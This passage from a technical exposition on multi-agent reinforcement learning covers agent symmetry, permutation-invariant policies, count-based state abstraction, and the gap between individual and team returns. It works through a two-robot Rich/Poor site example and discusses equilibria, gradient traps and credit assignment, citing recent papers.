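The worn wheel does not change the optimal values, which are still 50, 49 and 46, because robot 2 can make every move the team needs. But it reduces the number of optimal deterministic joint policies, out of 256, from 16 to one. In that policy, robot 2 moves when both robots are at the same site, and otherwise both stay. If robot 1 moved instead, the team's value from (Rich, Rich) would be about 48.2 rather than 49.

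Recording each robot's wheel wear in its local state restores the condition, as it did with the roles "first" and "second" earlier, because swapping the names then also swaps the wear. Whether agents count as identical therefore depends partly on how much the modeller includes in the local state.

### Rewards and starting states

A quantity is permutation-invariant if relabelling the agents leaves it unchanged, and permutation-equivariant if relabelling the agents relabels it in the same way. The team's earnings in a step are invariant, since they are 5 in both (Rich, Poor) and (Poor, Rich). The list of individual earnings is equivariant, since swapping the agents changes it from (4, 1) to (1, 4).

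An invariant kernel does not guarantee either property. Give robot 1 a better drill, so that it earns 6 when alone at Rich, and leave everything else as it was. The kernel is the same as before, but the team now earns 7 in (Rich, Poor) and 5 in (Poor, Rich). The optimal value is 70 from the first state and 68 from the second, because the team has to spend one step swapping places. To exclude such cases, the rewards must satisfy

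$$
R(Ms, Ma) = M\,R(s, a),
$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the list of all agents' rewards. Khan and colleagues do not state this condition, so strictly speaking their definition admits the robot with the better drill.

The team's value depends only on the sum of the rewards, so it is enough for that sum to be invariant, even if the list of rewards is not equivariant. For example, if robot 1 were credited with everything the team earns and robot 2 with nothing, the list would not be equivariant, but its sum would still be invariant.

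Expected returns also depend on where a run starts. Suppose that both robots always stay and that every run starts in (Rich, Poor). Robot 1 then has a return of 40 and robot 2 a return of 10, even though the policy gives both robots the same instruction. If half of the runs start in (Rich, Poor) and half in (Poor, Rich), each robot has an expected return of 25. For the names not to matter, the start distribution must therefore also be invariant to swapping them. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) lists this as a separate requirement.

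### Why the optimal value ignores names

Suppose that the kernel and the team reward $R(s,a)$, now meaning the sum, are both invariant. Then the optimal team value is invariant as well. The proof follows value iteration from $V_0(s) = 0$, written here as a single formula:

$$
V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big].
$$

$V_0$ is invariant because it is zero everywhere. Assume that $V_k$ is invariant, and apply the formula to the relabelled state $Ms$. The maximum is over all joint actions and the sum is over all next states. Every joint action can be written as $Ma$ for exactly one $a$, and every next state as $Ms'$ for exactly one $s'$, so

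$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{k+1}(Ms) &= \max_a \Big[ R(Ms,Ma) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(Ms' \mid Ms,Ma)\, V_k(Ms') \Big] \\
&= \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big] = V_{k+1}(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses the invariance of the reward, the kernel and $V_k$, once each. Every $V_k$ is therefore invariant, and so is the limit $V$. This does not depend on the start distribution, because $V$ gives a value for each starting state separately.

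The same substitution shows that $Q(Ms,Ma) = Q(s,a)$. In the two-site example, moving only robot 1 in state (Rich, Poor) has a Q-value of 46.4, and so does moving only robot 2 in state (Poor, Rich).

A learning algorithm can get more out of its data by relabelling the agents in a recorded step, which gives further steps that could equally well have happened. Hu, Hong and colleagues (2026) do this in *MASkillBlender* for teams of simulated humanoid robots that share one policy and one team reward. They prove that a relabelled sample yields the same policy gradient, the direction in which the algorithm adjusts the policy, as the original. The extra data therefore do no harm, but with exact values they would also add nothing to the gradient, so any gain has to come from the parts that the algorithm estimates, such as the value function.

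### An optimal policy that treats agents alike

A joint policy treats agents alike if it gives relabelled actions the same probability in relabelled states:

$$
\pi(Ma \mid Ms) = \pi(a \mid s).
$$

Tu and colleagues call such a policy permutation-invariant, and control theorists call it exchangeable. As a map from states to actions, the policy is equivariant.

No optimal deterministic policy has this property in the example. Swapping the robots leaves the state (Rich, Rich) unchanged, so a policy with the property would have to choose the same action for both robots there. Having both stay is worth 48.1 and having both move is worth 45.4, but sending exactly one away is worth 49.

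Randomness solves the problem. Take any optimal joint policy $\pi$ and average it over all relabellings:

$$
\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{M} \pi(Ma \mid Ms).
$$

Relabelling the agents in $s$ and $a$ only reorders the terms in $\bar\pi$, so $\bar\pi$ treats agents alike. Because $Q(Ms,Ma) = Q(s,a)$, a joint action $a$ is best in $s$ exactly when $Ma$ is best in $Ms$. The original policy picks only best actions, so $\bar\pi$ does too. Any mixture of best actions in an MDP is optimal, so $\bar\pi$ is also optimal.

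If the original policy always sends robot 1 away from (Rich, Rich), the averaged policy sends robot 1 away half of the time and robot 2 the other half. The robots' choices are correlated, so they need a common coin. *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2024) proves the corresponding result for teams whose states and actions may be continuous. When every agent knows everything, some optimal policy is exchangeable and depends only on the current state, but the agents' random choices may have to be correlated. Whether all agents can instead follow one rule independently depends on how the team breaks ties.

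Averaging also works for policies that are not optimal, but it takes more care. Relabelled copies of such a policy visit states with different frequencies, so mixing them state by state can change the return. Tu and colleagues instead average the discounted frequencies with which the policy visits each state-action pair, and compute a policy from the averaged frequencies. The total return is a sum over these frequencies, so it does not change, and every agent gets the same expected return.

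They use this to show that fairness does not reduce the achievable total in a symmetric problem. In their setting, a central operator allocates limited resources, such as ride requests, among many identical participants, such as taxis. For a broad class of fairness measures, they prove that a policy which maximises the total and treats participants alike is also the fairest.

This fairness applies to expected returns. In the example, a team that starts in (Rich, Rich) and always sends robot 1 away earns 49, of which robot 1 gets 11 and robot 2 gets 38. Under the averaged policy each robot expects 24.5, but in any run one of them gets 11 and the other 38. The robots could share the earnings within a run by changing places at every step, which is also optimal here because moving is free.

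When actions can be averaged, the agents do not need the common coin. Suppose that two pumps choose flows $u_1$ and $u_2$ to keep the cost $(u_1 + u_2 - 10)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2$ low. Flows of 3 and 7 have a cost of 58, as do flows of 7 and 3, but the average of the two plans, 5 and 5, has a cost of only 50. *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit* (2019) gives the general result. If a symmetric team's problem is convex in its policies, which roughly means that the cost of a blend of two plans is never more than the average of their costs, then averaging any set of policies over the agents gives a single policy that does at least as well when every agent uses it. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) calls such a team "symmetrically optimal". The robots' problem is not convex, because there is no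 action halfway between staying and moving.

### Counting agents instead of naming them

If the agents' names do not matter, a planner needs to know only how many agents are in each local state. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the waste in an ordinary table, which treats relabelled states as unrelated although they have identical rewards and transitions. An MDP homomorphism avoids this waste by mapping the original MDP to a smaller one while preserving rewards and combined transition probabilities.

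The map replaces a team's ordered list of local states with the number of agents in each local state, and its joint action with the number of agents in each local state that take each action. If two combinations of team state and joint action have the same counts, they differ only in how the agents are labelled, so a transition kernel that is invariant to relabelling gives them the same probability of reaching any new set of counts.

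The two robots then have three states instead of four, with two, one or no robots at Rich. The 16 combinations of state and joint action become 10, one for each of the six pairs in the table above and one for each of the four combinations that the swap does not change.

Larger teams save much more. Ten agents with five local states have $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 ordered team states. To count the unordered ones, picture ten stars in a row with four bars that divide them into five groups, one for each local state. Each arrangement of the 14 symbols is one set of counts, so there are

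$$
\binom{10 + 5 - 1}{5 - 1} = \binom{14}{4} = 1{,}001.
$$

The table shows the savings when each agent has two actions.

| Team | Ordered team states | Sets of counts | Ordered state-action pairs | Counted state-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 2 local states | 4 | 3 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 agents, 5 local states | 9,765,625 | 1,001 | 10 billion | 92,378 |
| 20 agents, 2 local states | 1,048,576 | 21 | About 1.1 trillion | 1,771 |

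With a fixed number of local states, the number of possible counts grows only polynomially in $N$, while the number of ordered states grows exponentially. But relabelling the agents can merge at most $N!$ ordered states into one, or about 3.6 million for ten agents. If each of the ten has 1,000 local states, counting reduces the $10^{30}$ ordered states only to about $3 \times 10^{23}$. Tu and colleagues can write the count-based problem as an exact linear programme, but they find that it takes too much computation to solve at scale and use reinforcement learning instead. For very large teams, proportions can replace counts.

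A plan made with counts may also require one of the two robots at Rich to move without specifying which one. Tu and colleagues choose with a random draw that favours no participant, which is the common coin again.

### The homogeneous Markov game

Chen, Li and Zhang turned these conditions into the definition of a class of games. A Markov game is homogeneous if it meets three conditions:

1. All agents have the same set of actions, and the state is a list of local states from one common set.
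2. The kernel is invariant and the list of rewards is equivariant.
3. Each agent has a function that turns the team state into its own view of it, and the list of views is equivariant.

The agents maximise the average of their rewards, which gives the same best policies as maximising the sum. The third condition is included so that the agents can share a policy, which Chen, Li and Zhang prove does not lower the best achievable team reward in such games. For example, suppose each robot's view lists its own site first and its partner's second. In the state (Rich, Poor), robot 1 has the view (Rich, Poor) and robot 2 has the view (Poor, Rich), and swapping the robots swaps their views. If both robots saw the raw team state instead, both would have the view (Rich, Poor) before the swap and (Poor, Rich) after it, so the list of views would not be equivariant.

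The original definition also requires each view to be a one-to-one function of the team state, which works for two agents but not for three. Swapping agents 2 and 3 must not change agent 1's view, so two different team states give agent 1 the same view and the function is not one-to-one. Hu and colleagues require only that the function be surjective, meaning that every possible view comes from some team state. This allows a view to leave out which agent is which, but also to leave out information that matters.

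Chen, Li and Zhang also use the cooperative navigation task described earlier, with landmarks as its goals, as their main example. An agent's local state contains its own position and velocity and the landmarks' positions, and its action is a change of velocity. The physics is the same for every agent, the rewards depend on distances and collisions, and each agent observes the others' positions relative to its own.

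Their other examples include drone surveillance, traffic made up of identical vehicles, and football without the goalkeeper. StarCraft battles qualify when the team has a single type of unit, as in the scenarios 3m, 8m and 25m, which have 3, 8 and 25 Marines.

Chen, Li and Zhang exclude battles with mixed units, such as 2s3z, 3s5z and MMM2, because their transitions are not invariant. For the same reason, they exclude a version of the navigation task that mixes two equally large groups, one of small, quick agents and one of larger, slower ones. They also exclude tasks in which each agent controls a different part of one robot's body, because the parts do not have the same actions and states.

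Whether a mixed team's transition kernel is invariant to exchanging agents depends on what the local state includes, as with the worn wheel. In StarCraft, the agents' views include each unit's type. If the local state also included the type, exchanging two agents' labels would exchange their types, and the kernel of 2s3z could be invariant. The difference between the units would then appear in the start distribution, because each agent's starting type is the same in every battle.

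### Agents of the same type

Conditions on the kernel, the rewards and the views are easy to check one by one, but a team may fail one of them without any effect on any agent's expected return. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) therefore defines interchangeable agents by their returns instead. It considers finite-horizon games in which each agent acts on its own observations and has its own rewards.

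A transformation $g$ exchanges agents, sending agent $i$ to the place of agent $\sigma(i)$, and may rename states, actions and observations to match. Applied to a joint policy $\pi$, it gives a policy $g \cdot \pi$, in which agent $\sigma(i)$ does what agent $i$ did before, under the new names. Wang and Lawry call $g$ a policy-evaluation symmetry if, for every policy and from every situation, agent $\sigma(i)$ has the same value under $g \cdot \pi$ as agent $i$ has under $\pi$. Two agents have the same type if some such symmetry takes one to the other. If $g$ also preserves the start distribution, the expected returns match:

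$$
J_{\sigma(i)}(g \cdot \pi) = J_i(\pi).
$$

The earlier example with two robots that always stay shows why the start distribution matters. When every run begins in (Rich, Poor), the left side is 10 and the right side is 40 for $i = 1$.

The test is strict because it applies to every policy. The team with the worn wheel has the same optimal values as before, but the swap fails Wang and Lawry's test because some policies lose value when the robots exchange roles. Equal rewards are not enough either. In a one-step game where both agents receive a reward of $a_1$, the action of agent 1, their returns are always equal, but only agent 1 affects the outcome.

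Preserving the transitions, observations and rewards separately is sufficient for a policy-evaluation symmetry. The proof is an induction like the one above, run backwards from the last step for a fixed policy. Wang and Lawry show by example that this condition is not necessary. Their game has two agents, two steps and three states, L, M and H, which add 0, 1 and 2 points to the rewards. If agent 1 plays 0 and agent 2 plays 1, each next state has probability 1/3. If they exchange actions, the probabilities of L, M and H become 5/12, 1/6 and 5/12, so the kernel is not invariant. But the expected number of points is 1 in both cases. The distribution of the agents' next observations is also the same, because the observation probabilities in M are halfway between those in L and H. The change in probabilities therefore never affects an expected return, whatever the agents do, so the two agents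 have the same type.

The example relies on expected values. The variance of the points is 2/3 in the first case and 5/6 in the second, so a risk-averse team could tell the agents apart. Wang and Lawry note this limitation.

Their definition is also looser than Khan and colleagues' condition in another way. For example, suppose three robots stand in a ring and each can block only the next one round. Moving every robot one place along leaves the kernel unchanged, and repeating this takes any robot to any other place, so all three have the same type. But swapping two of them reverses who blocks whom, so the kernel is invariant under only three of the six relabellings. Keeping only counts of agents would therefore lose information that the planner needs.

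Wang and Lawry do not prove that some optimal policy respects the symmetry. The averaging argument does not prove this in their setting, because the averaged policy may need shared randomness, which they rule out. They also leave the choice of transformations to the modeller and offer no algorithm for finding the symmetries of a given game.

### Nearly identical agents

Real robots are never quite identical. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mention small differences in power supply or build, and wind or uneven ground, which spoil another useful symmetry, the freedom to rotate the whole scene. They define a partially symmetric Markov game, in which a transformation may change the team reward by at most $\varepsilon$ and the transitions by at most $\delta$. The transition gap is the largest difference in the expected value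 of any function from a chosen class, evaluated at the next state. They prove that the optimal action values of a pair $(s,a)$ and its transformed copy differ by at most

$$
\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.
$$

Suppose the class includes the optimal value function, and let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the values of a pair and its copy. The immediate rewards contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to this difference. Future values contribute at most $\gamma(\delta + \Delta)$, where $\delta$ comes from the different transitions and $\Delta$ from the different values of the states they lead to. So $\Delta \le \varepsilon + \gamma(\delta + \Delta)$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound.

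For the robot with the worn wheel, $\varepsilon$ is 0. The largest gap in expected value occurs when both robots are at Poor and one of them moves. The expected next value is 50 if robot 2 moves and 48 if robot 1 moves, so $\delta = 2$. The bound is then $0.9 \times 2 / 0.1 = 18$, while the largest actual difference between optimal action values is 1.8. The bound allows for an error at every step, but this team can avoid the faulty wheel after the first step.

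A learning algorithm can do worse if it relies too heavily on a symmetry that holds only roughly. Yu and colleagues tested a network with exact rotational symmetry built in and found that its performance fell as they added noise that broke the symmetry. Their method first estimates the degree of symmetry $D$, between 0 and 1, by taking a transformed action in the transformed state and comparing the outcome with the transformed outcome of the original action. In training round $k$ it uses transformed data with probability $D e^{-\beta k}$, where $\beta$ sets the rate of decline. The probability declines because rough symmetry speeds up learning early on, but later the algorithm has to learn where the symmetry fails.

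The estimate $D$ ignores rewards and compares only next states, so it would rate the robot with the better drill as perfectly symmetric. It also depends on where the coordinates start, because it divides the squared distance between the two outcomes by the sum of their squared lengths. Outcomes at positions 1 and 3 on a line give $D = 0.8$, but moving the origin 100 units further away raises $D$ above 0.999.

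## How individual and joint expected returns differ

When both robots start at Rich and one leaves for good, that robot gets only 11 of the team's 49, so neither would volunteer to leave if it cared only about its own earnings. A learning algorithm for a team must therefore specify whose return to increase, and Khan and colleagues give three options.

### Three expected returns

An agent that treats its task as an ordinary MDP looks for the policy that maximises

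$$
\tilde{L}_n(\pi_n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[R_n],
$$

its own expected return, calculated with only its own policy in view. But the other agents' policies also affect that return. Let $\Pi = [\pi_1; \ldots; \pi_N]$ be the joint policy. The agent's expected return under everyone's policies is

$$
L_n(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\Pi}[R_n].
$$

Competing agents would each maximise their own $L_n$. A collaborative team maximises the team return,

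$$
L(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\Pi}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\Big] = \sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(\Pi).
$$

Khan and colleagues call $\tilde{L}_n$ a "cost" and $L_n$ a "loss". Both words usually mean something to minimise, but here higher is better throughout.

The value of $\tilde{L}_n$ depends on what the agent assumes about the others. Suppose both robots are at Rich and robot 1 plans to stay there. If it assumes it is alone, it expects 4 per step, or 40 over the run. If it assumes robot 2 moves with probability one half at every step, it expects 2 now and an average of 3 in each later step, for a return of $2 + 0.9 \times 30 = 29$. If robot 2 in fact stays forever, robot 1 gets 20, which is $L_1(\Pi)$.

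### Why the sum is exact but the best policies differ

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the quantities depend on one another, as the robots' earnings do. The equation $L(\Pi) = \sum_n L_n(\Pi)$ therefore holds exactly for every joint policy.

The same is not true of the maxima. Starting from (Rich, Rich), the best possible return for robot 1 is 38, which it gets if robot 2 leaves at once. The best possible return for robot 2 is also 38, but that requires robot 1 to leave. The two maxima add up to 76, while no joint policy earns more than 49. In general,

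$$
\max_{\Pi} \sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(\Pi) \;\le\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\Pi} L_n(\Pi),
$$

with equality only if some joint policy is best for every agent at once.

Suppose each robot decides in the first step whether to leave Rich, and both then stay where they are. Each earns 2 in the first step. A reward of $r$ in every later step is worth $0.9r + 0.81r + \cdots = 9r$, so a robot left alone at Rich gets $2 + 9 \times 4 = 38$.

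| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 1's return | Robot 2's return | Team return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Leaves | Stays | 11 | 38 | 49 |
| Stays | Leaves | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Leaves | Leaves | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 |

Robot 1 earns more by staying whether robot 2 stays (20 rather than 11) or leaves (38 rather than 6.5). The same is true for robot 2, so if each robot maximizes its own return, both stay and the team gets 40. This holds even if a robot can come back later. If robot 2 always stays, robot 1 gets 19.1 from a one-step visit to Poor, still less than the 20 it gets by staying.

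If the robots instead agree to toss one fair coin and send the loser away, each expects 24.5 before the toss, which is better than 20. After the toss, the loser expects only 11 and would rather break the agreement and stay. In a collaborative team the loser has no reason to do so, because every agent maximises $L$, which includes the winner's 38 as well as the loser's 11.

Selfish robots with a memory could also reach a total of 49. One robot leaves, and from then on they swap sites at every step. If either breaks the rota, both go to Rich for ever. The robot that leaves first gets 23.8 and the other gets 25.2. If the first robot refused to leave, it would get only 20. Later, a robot that refuses to give up its turn at Rich gets $4 + 0.9 \times 20 = 22$, compared with 25.8 for keeping to the rota. This plan needs memory because the team state does not record who broke the rota, and the policies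 of Khan and colleagues use only the current team state.

### An agent's effect on itself and on the others

Learning algorithms usually follow the gradient of the expected return. Since $L$ is a sum, its gradient with respect to agent $n$'s policy splits into two parts:

$$
\nabla_{\pi_n} L(\Pi) = \underbrace{\nabla_{\pi_n} L_n(\Pi)}_{\text{effect on its own return}} + \underbrace{\sum_{m \neq n} \nabla_{\pi_n} L_m(\Pi)}_{\text{effect on the others' returns}}.
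$$

An agent that learns only from its own rewards follows the first part and omits the second.

In the one-time decision above, let robot $n$ leave with probability $p_n$, independently of the other robot. Averaging over the four rows of the table gives the effects of a small increase in $p_1$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial p_1} &= -9 - 22.5\,p_2, \\
\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial p_1} &= 18 - 22.5\,p_2, \\
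\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_1} &= 9 - 45\,p_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

If robot 2 always stays, leaving lowers robot 1's return by 9 and raises robot 2's by 18, so the team gains 9. Robot 1's own return always falls as $p_1$ rises, so a selfish learner never leaves. The team's gradient is positive as long as $p_2$ is below 0.2. Above that, the risk that both robots end up at Poor outweighs the benefit.

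Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove a version of this split for language models. Several models answer the same question, and a router picks one answer, the only one that earns a reward. Under the "winner-take-all" rule, the model that gave this answer receives the whole reward, so the system's expected reward is the sum of the models' individual expected rewards. Ben-Gal and Tong show that each model then follows the exact gradient of its own expected reward. This differs from the gradient of the system's expected reward by the model's effect on its competitors' expected rewards.

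In the example, the router picks model 1 with probability 0.8 and model 2 with probability 0.2, and a correct answer is worth 1. If both answers are correct, winner-take-all gives model 1 an average reward of 0.8, although the system would do equally well without it. If only model 2 is correct, model 1 receives 0, but its presence lowers the system's expected reward from 1 to 0.2, so its contribution is −0.8.

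The second part of the gradient is zero if an agent's actions never affect anyone else's return. This happens when each agent's reward and next local state depend only on its own state and action. Each agent can then maximise its own return and the team will still reach its optimum. The two robots satisfy only the condition on next states, because they move independently but split the reward when they meet.

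### Team optimum, equilibrium and person-by-person optimum

These returns give three notions of a "best" joint policy. A team optimum maximises $L(\Pi)$ over all joint policies. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can increase its own return $L_n$ by changing only its own policy. At a person-by-person optimum, no agent can increase the team return $L$ by changing only its own policy. The two-robot decision shows how the three differ.

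| Joint plan from (Rich, Rich) | Robots' returns | Team return | Nash equilibrium? | Person-by-person optimal? | Team optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 20 and 20 | 40 | Yes | No | No |
| Robot 1 leaves, robot 2 stays | 11 and 38 | 49 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both leave | 6.5 and 6.5 | 13 | No | No | No |
| Each leaves with probability 0.2, independently | 20.9 and 20.9 | 41.8 | No | Yes | No |

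When both robots stay, either could raise the team return to 49 by leaving, but this would reduce its own return. When only robot 1 leaves, it could raise its own return to 20 by staying instead, but the team return would fall by 9.

The last plan is person-by-person optimal because, when one robot leaves with probability 0.2, changing the other's probability of leaving doesn't change the team's expected return. If robot 1 always stays, the team expects $0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 49 = 41.8$, and if it always leaves, the team expects $0.8 \times 49 + 0.2 \times 13 = 41.8$. Neither robot can improve on 41.8 alone, but together they could reach 49.

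Every team optimum is person-by-person optimal, because changing one agent's policy also changes the joint policy. Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2023) point out in *Optimality of Independently Randomized Symmetric Policies for Exchangeable Stochastic Teams* that a person-by-person optimum is the same as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which every agent's payoff is the team's. This is why some authors use "Nash equilibrium" for both. In a collaborative Markov team the agents have separate rewards, so the reader has to check which payoff the term refers to.

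### When improving one agent at a time is enough

Person-by-person optimality is much easier to check than team optimality, because it only requires solving one agent's problem at a time while the other agents' policies stay fixed. In some teams, this check is enough. A team is static if what each member observes depends only on chance, not on what other members do. According to Sanjari and colleagues, Radner's 1962 results show that every person-by-person optimum of a static team is globally optimal if the cost function is convex and meets some minor regularity conditions, which Krainak and others later relaxed.

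The two pumps from the last section show why this works. They minimise the cost $(u_1 + u_2 - 10)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2$, so the best flow for pump 1, given the other's flow, is $u_1 = (10 - u_2)/2$. Starting from flows of 5 and 5, pump 1 changes to 2.5, then pump 2 changes to 3.75, then pump 1 to 3.125, and so on. Both flows approach 10/3, where the cost is 33.3, the lowest possible. When neither pump can lower the cost alone, both partial derivatives are zero, and a smooth convex function has its minimum wherever all its partial derivatives are zero.

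Smoothness matters here because, when a convex cost has kinks, the pumps can be at flows that neither can improve alone but that they could improve together. Suppose that the cost is $3|u_1 - u_2| + |u_1 - 10| + |u_2 - 10|$. At flows of 0 and 0, the cost is 20. If one pump alone raises its flow by 1, its target term falls by 1 but the mismatch term rises by 3. Flows of 10 and 10 would reduce the cost to 0.

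In a dynamic team, when one member's action affects what another observes, the action also serves as a signal. The total cost can then fail to be convex in the policies, even if the cost function is convex. Sanjari and colleagues cite a counterexample by Hans Witsenhausen and conclude that, in this case, person-by-person optimality generally doesn't settle whether the policies are optimal for the team.

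This kind of failure can occur without hidden information. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a single-state game in which two agents each choose $a$ or $b$ at every step. The team earns 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 if they differ. If both always choose $b$, an agent that switches alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0. Always choosing $b$ is therefore person-by-person optimal, although the team would earn twice as much if both chose $a$.

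Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the two agents choose $a$. The team's average reward is

$$
J(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \nabla J = (3q - 1,\; 3p - 1).
$$

If both probabilities of choosing $a$ are below one third, both entries of the gradient are negative, and gradient ascent takes the agents to the worse solution. A single controller would avoid this problem because it could choose $(a,a)$ with probability $x$ and $(b,b)$ otherwise, and its expected reward, $1 + x$, would increase with $x$. Two agents who independently choose $a$ with probability $x$ often fail to match, so their expected reward falls from 1 at $x = 0$ to 2/3 at $x = 1/3$, then rises to 2 at $x = 1$.

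Zhang and colleagues use the Nash gap to measure how far an agent is from the person-by-person condition. An agent's Nash gap is the most the team could gain if only that agent changed its policy. At $(b,b)$ both agents' gaps are zero, but the team's reward is 1 per step below the team optimum.

This shortfall has no upper limit. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) describes a repeated game in which two agents with two actions each can settle on an equilibrium where each agent's return is $2a/(1-\beta)$ below the team optimum. Here $\beta$ is the discount factor and $a$ can be any positive number. With $a = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the difference is 20.

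### Local rewards do not remove the problem

Zhang and colleagues show that these traps can remain when the transitions link the agents, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. In their example, each of two agents is in local state A, B or C, and chooses between $a$ and $b$. The choice matters only in state A.

| Agent's situation | Its reward | Its next state |
|---|---|---|
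| In A, chooses $a$ | 0 | B with probability 0.99, otherwise A |
| In A, chooses $b$ | 1 | A with probability 0.99, otherwise B |
| In B, the other agent also in B | 0 | C with probability 0.9, otherwise A |
| In B, the other agent elsewhere | 0 | B with probability 0.9, otherwise A |
| In C | 10 | A with probability 0.9, otherwise C |

The agents follow the same rules, so swapping them changes nothing. They interact only in state B, where an agent can move to the profitable state C only if the other agent is also in B. The objective is the long-run average of the sum of their rewards. This average is about 6.18 per step if both agents always choose $a$ and about 1.87 if both always choose $b$.

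Each agent's policy is the probability of choosing $a$ in state A. When both probabilities are zero, the derivative of the team's average reward with respect to either one is about −4.69. Zhang and colleagues prove that if both probabilities start small enough, gradient ascent on the team's reward takes them to zero, so the agents learn to always choose $b$.

An agent that tries $a$ on its own gives up a guaranteed reward of 1 and then waits in B for about ten steps without reward, unless the other agent joins it. The benefit requires both agents to be in B together. If each chooses $a$ with a small probability $p$, the expected loss is proportional to $p$, while the expected gain from both choosing it is proportional to $p^2$, so the loss outweighs the gain when $p$ is small enough. This happens even though neither agent is selfish, since both follow the gradient of the full team return.

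The trap is harder to escape in this example because the agents see only their own local states. If agent 1 could see agent 2 waiting in B, it would lose 1 in reward by choosing $a$, but the two would be together in B at the next step with probability $0.99 \times 0.9 \approx 0.89$. From there each has a 90 per cent chance of reaching C. Sharing states, as agents in a collaborative Markov team do, would therefore give them a way out. It would not help in the game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, where the agents already know everything except each other's next choice.

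To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues add a bonus to the objective for the entropy, or randomness, of each agent's policy. They prove that, under certain conditions, a strong enough bonus removes the inferior solutions and their algorithm then approaches the best policy for the modified objective. This policy can be far from the best one for the original objective. In the game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a bonus with weight 1 leaves a single optimum, where each agent chooses $a$ about 80 per cent of the time. The team then earns an average of 1.33 per step instead of 2.

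### Sum, average and minimum

Khan and colleagues define the team's goal as a sum but divide it by $N$ when they present their learning algorithm. The division doesn't change the best policies for a team of fixed size, but it matters when the number of agents can change. In the two-site example, adding a third robot would leave the team's maximum total reward at 5 per step but lower the average per robot from 2.5 to 1.67.

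Maximising the lowest individual return is a different objective from maximising the team return. Khan and colleagues report the lowest reward of any agent in their navigation task, although their algorithm maximises the average. A high minimum means that no agent did badly, but a change of policy can raise the sum while lowering the minimum. When robot 1 leaves Rich for good, the team return rises from 40 to 49, and the lower of the two individual returns falls from 20 to 11.

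With a coin toss, one also has to specify whether to take the minimum before or after the expectation. The lower of the two expected returns is 24.5, but the expected value of the lower return is 11.

The rota gives each robot at least 23.8 and still earns the team 49, so the sum and the minimum can both be high when moves carry no charge. With a charge of 1 per move, the two objectives conflict. If robot 1 leaves at once and stays away, the team return is 48 and robot 1 gets 10. If the robots swap sites once, after seven steps of this arrangement, robot 1 gets 22.4, robot 2 gets 24.6 and the team gets 47.0. A team that maximises the sum would reject this swap, even though it more than doubles the lower return and reduces the team return by less than 1.

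### The learning signal in a large team

An agent that learns from the team return follows the right gradient but has to estimate it from sample runs. The team return in each run also depends on the random choices of all the agent's teammates, which may affect the return much more than the agent's own choices do.

Suppose that 50 pairs of robots work in 50 separate valleys, each with its own Rich and Poor sites and the one-time decision described above. In one valley, robot 2 always stays, so robot 1 adds 9 to the team return by leaving. In each of the other 49, both robots leave with probability 0.2. The return of each of these pairs has a standard deviation of 7.2, so their total has a standard deviation of $7.2 \times \sqrt{49} = 50.4$. Robot 1 has to detect an effect of 9 against this variation, although the other valleys are irrelevant to its decision.

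When each agent has its own reward, an agent's gradient estimate can leave out the rewards that the agent doesn't affect. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) writes agent $i$'s gradient as a sum of terms, one for its effect on the future rewards of each agent $j$. An upper bound on the variance of this estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The paper's method lowers the variance by removing the terms that are zero on average. In the valleys example, it could remove 98 of the 100 terms.

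How fast does the noise grow when all agents receive one shared return? Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use an approximation in which the variance of an agent's gradient estimate is

$$
\sigma_{\text{self}}^2 + (N-1)\,\sigma_{\text{others}}^2,
$$

where $\sigma_{\text{self}}^2$ comes from the agent's own random choices and $\sigma_{\text{others}}^2$ from those of each teammate. They tested this in a one-step game in which $N$ agents each assign a unit of demand to one of $N$ resources and share the cost of congestion. The exact gradient is known in this game, so they could measure the error directly. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, slightly faster than in proportion to $N$.

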